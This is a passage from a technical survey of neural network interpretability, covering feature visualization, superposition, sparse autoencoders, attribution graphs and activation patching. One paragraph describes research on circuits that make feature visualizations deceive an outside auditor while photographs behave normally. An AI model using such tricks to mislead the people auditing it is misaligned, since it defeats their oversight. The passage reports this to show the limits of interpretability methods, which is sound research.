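Participants without references were right 60% of the time on the last task, presumably because they guessed that the main object mattered. Optimized images raised accuracy by eight percentage points, but the alternatives, including a mixture of optimized images and photographs, helped about as much. The optimized images do contain causal information, but they showed no advantage over photographs in this experiment.

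A later study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used the first task to compare networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Larger models and larger training sets did not make the units easier to understand, and no modern network did better than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old.

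### Pictures that deceive

These experiments tested whether pictures help people. Geirhos, Zimmermann, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* whether a picture has to be related to a neuron's normal behaviour at all.

The team built small circuits that made the pictures misleading. The circuits work because a network can easily distinguish optimized images from photographs. When the input is a photograph, the altered neuron responds as it did before, so the network's behaviour on photographs doesn't change. When the input looks like an image being optimized, a different signal takes over and steers the picture towards an arbitrary pattern chosen by the designer.

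This matters mainly if someone has a reason to cheat, such as a company whose model an outside auditor will inspect. But the team also found a weaker version of the problem in ordinary networks, which processed photographs of a class very differently from images optimized for the same class through much of the network. A picture that accurately shows what maximizes a neuron can therefore be a poor guide to how the neuron handles photographs. The team also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed to work only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

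Defenders of feature visualization gave a good reply before any of these experiments. A 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues listed the optimized picture as only one of seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. Others used photographs, drawn curves, the weights into and out of the neurons, and a version of the detector with weights set by hand. A circuit designed to produce a misleading picture would still fail the test with photographs, because the photographs that activated its neurons would not match the picture.

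That reply supports the conclusions about curve detectors better than it supports the everyday use of pictures, because researchers carry out all seven checks on very few neurons. Users of a semantic dictionary see hundreds of pictures that nobody has checked this way, and are expected to read each one as the neuron's meaning.

### Neurons with several meanings

Another difficulty is that a neuron may have several meanings. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They wrote that the pictures showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called such neurons polysemantic.

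Polysemantic neurons are a much bigger problem for circuits research than for interfaces, which can show several pictures for a neuron instead of one. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and a researcher can't study any of them on its own.

The essay offered an explanation based on one circuit. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the network appeared to spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so the network could use the same neurons for both and still distinguish them later. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

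Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when this happens. PAIR's co-founder Wattenberg was one of its core contributors. The network receives a list x of features, compresses it to a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Training minimizes the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂, with more weight on the important features. If the features are usually present, the network stores as many as it has room for and leaves out the rest. As they become rarer, it stores more of them, with overlap. With five features and two numbers to store them in, the network stores the two most important features at right angles when features are common, then four in two opposite pairs as they become rarer, and finally all five as the corners of a pentagon.

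A simple calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are each present (1) or absent (0), and the network can store only one number. It could store x₁ − x₂, reading a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This works unless both features are present, when they cancel and the network misses both, giving a squared error of 2.

If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present 0.25% of the time, and sharing gives an average error of 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. Storing only the first feature and always guessing 0.05 for the second gives an average error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, more than nine times as much. If each is present 60% of the time, sharing gives an average error of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, while storing only one feature gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

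The model shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training and produce polysemantic neurons, but not that every polysemantic neuron in a large network comes from superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one in the direction (1, 1) and the other in the direction (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features because neither direction lines up with a single neuron. This isn't superposition, because the layer has as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles.

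### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, no set of pictures of single neurons can show them all separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* looks for the hidden features with a second network. This sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations a, rewrites them as a much longer list f, and reconstructs the original from that list:

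f = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second penalizes activity in f. For a layer of 500 neurons, f might have 4,000 units, of which perhaps 20 are active for any one input. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original layer, and researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. Unlike TCAV, the method needs no examples of a concept.

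Researchers also applied the method to InceptionV1, the network where the problem began. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the orientations covered by single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. This is encouraging because the gaps gave the researchers an independent reason to expect those features.

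In most cases there is no such check. A sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct activations, and it may do so with units that the original network doesn't use. Readable units can also reflect patterns in the input data that the network merely passes along, and the usual overall scores often don't distinguish these from features the network learned to compute. Even so, superposition became the standard account. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes recent evidence that suggests networks encode features in superposition.

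### Was the early evidence misread?

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people who had proposed superposition, rejected the evidence for it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and Olah misread the car circuit. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination of neurons and recover the car. Cammarata reports that none does, and says he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

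He now also thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This contradicts the 2020 essay, which he co-wrote. The old methods could help decide between the two interpretations. If he is right, drawings of a V without fur or headlights should activate the neuron. The V shape would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

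He bases his argument about the rest of InceptionV1 on retraining the network. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He made architectural changes of a kind that have since become common, kept the network's size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to unrelated things, as superposition would predict.

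Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning grows from a starting point during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common.

He extends the claim to language models, where earlier results had been discouraging. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata's team treated each neuron's positive and negative activations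 as two separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of the poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the jump between them isn't progress on a single scale. GPT-4's explanations had to predict how a neuron's activation varied, whereas the audit tested whether the neuron responded mainly to one thing. Cammarata says his figure depends on the cutoff he uses for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers would disagree about whether these are separate things.

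The vision results are also hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found no modern network easier to understand than InceptionV1. Their participants judged units in several whole networks, while Cammarata changed one network and examined it with better tools, so both results could be right. Giving outside participants the same task on his retrained network would help settle the question. A full account would also have to explain the curve detectors that the sparse autoencoder found in InceptionV1's early layers, since the car circuit and the poorly designed last layer are much later in the network. Elhage's toy model still shows that superposition can happen, but Cammarata disputes whether it explains what people saw in larger networks.

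### Replies and further tests

Immediate reactions were mixed, and the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his objection that the work stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

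In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

- A second model used a description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
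- A simulation of the neuron's strong activations, based on the description alone, recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

The first test closely resembles Borowski's, with a language model in place of the human participant, and it is easy for the same reason, since random text is usually nothing like the text that activates a neuron. The simulation is more demanding because a vague description would not reproduce the neuron's effect. The last is a form of feature visualization for text, and like the original it shows what drives a neuron to an extreme. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that most have a single dominant role and that the others have only a few. The earlier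 *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits a neuron into a few meanings, but starts from the view that neurons are polysemantic, so the two approaches differ more in emphasis than in method.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that pictures and dataset examples show what activates a neuron, but not what it adds to the network's computation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about password-cracking software, for John the Ripper, and in one about the Bible, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look clearly polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

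The two uses of "John" are still unrelated. Whether the neuron has one function or two depends on whether a researcher wants to predict its output or understand when the model uses it.

Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for every word or word fragment. According to the post, Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model, which is always active,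 out of the count. With that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%.

These counts measure how many neurons a model needs, not whether each has a clear meaning, so they don't test Cammarata's 90% estimate. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

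## Graphs of how neurons and features connect

To show how a network gets from wheels and windows to a car, researchers draw graphs in which the nodes are things the network detects and the edges are connections between them. A list of neurons would not explain this, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presented such graphs for whole classes of images and called them attribution graphs. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) presented graphs called circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, also used the name "attribution graph", for a graph of how a language model responds to one prompt.

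An edge means something different in each graph, even though the drawings look alike. One way to see the difference is to ask whether someone who had only the graph could predict the effect of removing a node by fixing its activation at zero.

### Summit: counts over a class of images

Inspecting explanations one image at a time soon gets tiresome, so Hohman and colleagues wanted to summarize how a network represents a class. They used InceptionV1 and ImageNet's 1.2 million images, which are divided into 1,000 classes. Each node in their graphs is a channel in one of the network's nine main layers. They built a graph for each class in four steps.

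1. For each image, they recorded every channel's highest activation at any position. In each layer, they listed the channels from the highest down until the list made up 3% of the layer's total. Each channel's count is the number of images in the class that put it on the list.

2. For each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, they computed what the earlier channel contributed to the later one at every position and kept the highest value. The edge's weight is the number of images in which the earlier channel was among the five strongest inputs to the later one.

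3. They scored the nodes with Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. A node's score depends on its own count and on its connections to other high-scoring nodes.

4. In each layer, they kept the highest-scoring nodes until these held 7.5% of the layer's total score.

As an invented example, suppose a hand detector is among the five strongest inputs to a later channel in 900 of a class's 1,300 images. The edge between them has a weight of 900, regardless of how much of the later channel's input the hand detector supplied in those images.

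Summit draws each node as the optimized picture for its channel. In the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the early layers had no fish detectors but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for scales and fish bodies appeared only in a middle layer, and there were none for a fish's eyes, face or fins. The team found that most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because its spines are venomous, had no people detectors.

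The comparison makes it very likely that the tench graph contains people detectors because people appear in the photographs. Hohman and colleagues also concluded that the network uses these detectors to represent the tench, but the evidence for that is weaker. A people detector responds to a photograph of an angler whether or not it raises the tench score. The graph stops at the last of the nine layers, so it has no node for the score. The team doesn't report switching off the people detectors or testing the network on photographs of tench without people.

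They found that high counts could mislead. Five channels responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image, but still appeared important in many classes. The team excluded these channels and recomputed all the graphs. That dealt with the obvious cases, but a high count is no better evidence of importance for a channel whose picture looks relevant.

### *Zoom In*: the network's own weights

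The circuits in *Zoom In* don't depend on a set of images, because their edges are the weights that training produced. Olah and colleagues organized the essay around three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
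3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" modelled its three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper's own third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support. It reported curve detectors in several well-known vision networks but described this evidence as anecdotal. If the claim were false, circuits research could continue, but its results for one network would reveal less about others.

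The curve detectors were also their main example of a feature. These neurons, in an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The essay's seven arguments that they really detect curves are:

1. Images optimized to activate them show curves.
2. The photographs that activate them strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate them moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or slightly different orientations.
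3. They respond to synthetic images of curves near the right orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. If a researcher rotates a photograph that activates one detector, that detector gradually stops responding and the one for the next orientation starts.
5. Their incoming weights amount to an understandable method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use them detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
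7. Artificial neurons behave much like them when researchers set the weights by hand to follow the same method.

Tests with images can miss a stimulus that nobody thought to try. Examining the incoming weights helps, since any stimulus has to act through them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in those weights, although they didn't understand the role of many of the smaller ones.

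The link between two of these channels is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an early, simpler curve detector connects to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. Many of the grids are slightly simplified because they combine two successive sets of weights and ignore the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

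The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The weights also encode position. For example, the neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it should be.

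Olah and colleagues planned to test this account by editing the weights and to publish the results in a later article. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, lists nine articles in its circuits series. One rebuilds the curve circuit by hand, but none deals specifically with dog heads.

### Anthropic's replacement model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention heads move information between tokens, and layers of neurons process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues considered these neurons too polysemantic to make good nodes in a graph, so they trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the neuron layers.

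This network, a cross-layer transcoder, is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original got right, but with less than 80% confidence.

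To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back to the replacement model as constants and freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the original model's values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it might do so by a different mechanism.

The graph's nodes are the features active at each token, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

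edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t, including routes through the frozen attention heads. This is the activation-times-gradient formula from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. It was an approximation there, but it is exact in the corrected replacement model, because nothing nonlinear remains on a direct route between two features.

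The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature receives edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, for a total of 3, and becomes active when its total input exceeds 1.2. If a researcher removes the source of the first edge and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1 and the feature switches off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The method ignores the signs of the edges and converts the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of each node on every other is

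B = A + A² + A³ + …

which adds up the paths of every length. In another invented example, a Texas feature gets 80% of its input from a Dallas feature, and the output "Austin" gets 50% of its input from Texas and 10% directly from Dallas. The influence of Dallas on "Austin" is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

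The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, a prompt that involved completing an acronym activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts. The team treated the three as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the task.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

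The graph contained a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, Dallas features activated Texas features, and "capital" features activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activated features that promote saying "Austin".

The team then intervened in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

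The substitution is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. The team also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. But the experiments pushed features to negative multiples of their original activations instead of just removing them, because setting features to zero often had too little effect on the answer. That could happen if the graph was missing some of the features that carry the same information.

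### Removing a node

| | Summit | Circuits in *Zoom In* | Anthropic's attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Channels | Neurons or other directions | Transcoder features at each token, plus tokens, errors and outputs |
| What an edge measures | Number of images in which one channel was among the five strongest inputs to another | Weight between two features | Activation multiplied by weight, in the replacement model |
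| Inputs | All training images of one class | Any image | One prompt |
| Checks | Training photographs and a comparison with another class | Seven arguments for curve detectors; weight edits planned for dog heads | Interventions in the original model |
| Prediction if a node is removed | A guess about which later channels might change | Direction of the change in later features, for any image | Size and direction of the change, for one prompt |

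Summit provides the least evidence about what would happen if a channel were removed. Its tench graph has no edges to the tench score, so it doesn't show whether the network would recognize fewer tench without its people detectors. The graph also leaves out most inhibition, because a connection that only inhibits never has a high positive value. As a result, it wouldn't show that removing one channel makes another more active.

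The dog-head circuit supports a more precise prediction. Without the left-facing detectors, the right-facing pathway should lose a source of inhibition, and the neurons that combine the two should respond less to dogs facing left. This prediction applies to new photographs and could be wrong. The size of the change is harder to predict, because eyes, fur and snouts also affect the later head detectors by more direct routes.

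Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in the graph in turn and measuring the change in later features. The graph's influence scores and the measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The scores are therefore a fairly good guide to which removals matter most, though the test does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

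The team also compared three ways of predicting how much removing a feature would change the model's output. Influence did best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output, and then its activation. This is a reason for caution about Summit's node counts, which are based on activation, although the experiment used a different kind of network.

Some of the agreement comes from the design of the experiments. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match the graph, so the real test is whether the indirect effects match too. The team found that small changes to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but increasingly different effects in the layers after that.

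The predictions held only partly for the addition problem 36 + 59. Its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, the last-digit path collapsed, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Haiku output 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit was wrong, as expected from the graph. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, so by the same reasoning suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91.

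The transcoder can also simplify a mechanism too much. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the graph from a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model relies on that reinforcement, the simpler graph doesn't show what would happen if someone interrupted the reinforcement halfway.

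### Where the graphs fail

Freezing attention causes the most serious problem. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to it. Someone relying on the graph would have no reason to expect that removing the first "Aunt" could change the prediction. The team's own interventions would also miss this effect, because they keep attention frozen.

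The errors can also hide a mechanism. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team could not trace what made the model refuse. The graphs normally leave out inactive features too, even when the model's answer depends on something having switched them off. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for declining to answer.

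Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successful cases. The Dallas experiments are good evidence about one prompt, but they don't show how often the model answers such questions in two steps.

### One term, two methods

*Circuit Tracing* does not mention Summit in its discussion of related work. It describes its core logic as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, who had already used transcoders to build graphs for single prompts, and its approach as close to the original spirit of *Zoom In*. Summit's attribution graphs and those in *Circuit Tracing* share a name and the general idea of drawing influence between internal units, but they have different nodes, edges and pruning rules. Nothing in the method suggests that Anthropic's researchers took it from Summit.

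The *Circuit Tracing* team probably knew about Summit, though. *Zoom In* cites the Summit paper and thanks Hohman, and Olah and Shan Carter worked on both *Zoom In* and *Circuit Tracing*. But Olah had started tracing neurons through their weights in 2018, before Summit appeared, so the idea of a circuit didn't come from Summit either.

The evidence of borrowing in the other direction is much better. Hohman and colleagues took their example photographs from the appendix of *Feature Visualization* and named *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as an inspiration for their graph's design.

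### Open tools and automatic labels

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the method in May 2025. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs for open models, displays them in a browser and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type a prompt and get a graph within seconds.

In a later review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organizations report that visitors to Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs and that the first replications reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models. They also describe another limitation, which is that a graph is an "execution trace". It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not the model's general method for adding numbers. Other researchers had found evidence that models arrange numbers along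 a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead show separate features for different combinations of digits, so the transcoder may have broken up a simpler structure.

Anthropic soon worked on the attention problem. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

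Labelling and grouping still took a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping and found no method that covered all the groups they needed. Several later projects tried again:

- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups the features of an existing graph into labelled supernodes.
- *ADAG* (2026) has a language model describe each group from what activates it and what it adds to the output. Its tests on Llama 3.1 include questions like the one about Dallas.
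- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the labels and uses them to search for interesting graphs. Its grouping method ignores the edges, along with each feature's layer and position in the prompt, and the study covers one model and 15 reference graphs.

Better labels make a graph faster to read but don't make its edges more accurate, so users still need to test the edges by intervening on features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training transcoders, makes this easier by letting users group features on the screen and intervene on the whole group.

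Researchers have also extended the graphs beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts them to a version of Gemma 3 that answers questions about images. Making a graph for a simple question takes about 20 minutes on one high-end chip. *DifFRACT* (2026) draws the graphs for image generators and repeats the removal test, switching off one source at a time in the original model. The median rank correlations between the graph and the measured effects were 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57 for three generators.

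## Reading and changing what a language model represents

Replacing Texas features with California features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku made it answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Visualization researchers built displays of models before they ran experiments of this kind. In 2019, Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center released BertViz, a tool that draws the attention patterns inside language models. A year later, Vig and several colleagues overwrote those patterns to find out what they caused.

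### Attention drawn as lines

To set how much information flows between words, an attention head computes a query vector q for the word that receives it and a key vector k for each word that might supply it. In GPT-2, these are the word itself and all the earlier ones. The attention weights are

softmax(q · k₁/√d, q · k₂/√d, …, q · kₙ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a word can attend to two words with scores of 2 and 0, for example, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12.

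The largest version of BERT has 384 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for every input. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, describes three views of them:

- The attention-head view writes the text out twice and draws a line from each word to the words it attends to. Heavier lines mean more attention.
- The model view shows a thumbnail for every head in every layer.
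- The neuron view multiplies the query and key entry by entry, so the user can see which entries produce a high score.

Some heads had simple patterns. In one GPT-2 head, each word attended to the word before it. In another, attention faded with distance, and in the neuron view, a few entries of the vectors appeared to be responsible.

Vig also used the tool to look for gender bias. GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as if the nurse were speaking. When "She" was replaced with "He", it continued as if the doctor were speaking. In one head that seemed to link pronouns to people, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

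The picture fits the model's behaviour but, like an LSTMVis display, doesn't show what caused it. Vig acknowledged that attention may be of limited value for explaining single predictions, and planned to let users modify attention or edit neurons. A later tool, *AttentionViz* (2023), places queries and keys in a shared plot so that users can look for trends in how a head behaves. This makes it easier to judge a head from more than one sentence, but still doesn't show what causes the model's behaviour.

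### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used a method from statistics to study cause in language models. They wanted to connect a network's internal parts to its behaviour, a connection that probes and behavioural tests alone do not make. Gehrmann had earlier helped build LSTMVis.

Causal mediation analysis separates the ways a cause produces an effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change to the text and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

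The team gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and measured

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

They then replaced "nurse" with "man". The size of an effect is the new y divided by the original y, minus 1. The following numbers are invented.

| Effect | Word in the sentence | Neuron's activation | y | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | nurse | as for "nurse" | 0.5 | – |
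| Total | man | as for "man" | 4 | 4/0.5 − 1 = 7 |
| Direct | man | held as for "nurse" | 3 | 3/0.5 − 1 = 5 |
| Indirect | nurse | set as for "man" | 1.5 | 1.5/0.5 − 1 = 2 |

The indirect effect measures the neuron's influence on y. When the model reads "nurse" but this one neuron has the activation it would have had for "man", y triples.

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they don't always. Suppose two neurons raise y to 4 only if both have their "man" activations. Changing either one alone leaves y unchanged, so each has an indirect effect of 0, but changing both has an effect of 7.

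In one example from the study, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. The total effect is about 93.

Only part of that is bias. If the model had treated "he" and "she" as equally likely after "nurse", y would have been 1 for "nurse" and still about 13 for "man", a total effect of about 12. The total effect and the indirect effects of neurons therefore both combine a stereotype about nurses with ordinary knowledge of what "man" means. This objection applies less to the experiments on attention heads because they only exchange one pronoun for another.

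### Ten heads out of 144

The attention experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The team changed "she" to "he" and recorded each head's attention. They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing a head's attention with what they had recorded for that head.

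The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Vig and colleagues added heads to the intervention one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5.

The team studied neurons using 2,873 sentences about professions. About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the full effect, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer.

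The effects of changing each head separately added up to roughly the effect of changing all the heads together, with a difference of at most 11.3%. For neurons, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Most of the neurons' influence therefore depends on combinations, as in the example with two neurons, so a ranking of neurons tested one at a time would describe it poorly.

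One of the three most influential heads attended directly to the person who fit the stereotype. Vig had already picked out this head by eye in 2019 as one that links pronouns to people, so in this one case the display had led to a part of the model that mattered. Most heads contributed little, however, and a user browsing thumbnails cannot tell an influential head from one that has an equally striking pattern but little effect.

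The effects were much smaller in a model with random weights, so they came from training. On the pronoun sentences, they mostly grew with model size, from 0.12 in the smallest trained version of GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed, and for one of them, whether the effect appeared concentrated in a few heads depended on how the team scored the continuations.

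### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call this kind of intervention activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. It lists causal mediation analysis among the technique's other names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls it a variant of causal mediation analysis and cites the gender-bias study.

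*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for people who aren't experts, gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The user runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation contains enough of the difference between the two prompts to affect the answer. Researchers repeat the test across layers, positions in the text and pairs of prompts.

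Patching has the same problem with combinations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measurement, the indirect effect, mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit, patching could miss components whose importance depends on the state of others, or make them look more important than they were. A component with an indirect effect of zero may therefore still matter. The paper also finds that the obvious remedies, such as patching groups of components, fail in predictable ways.

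### A board inside a list of moves

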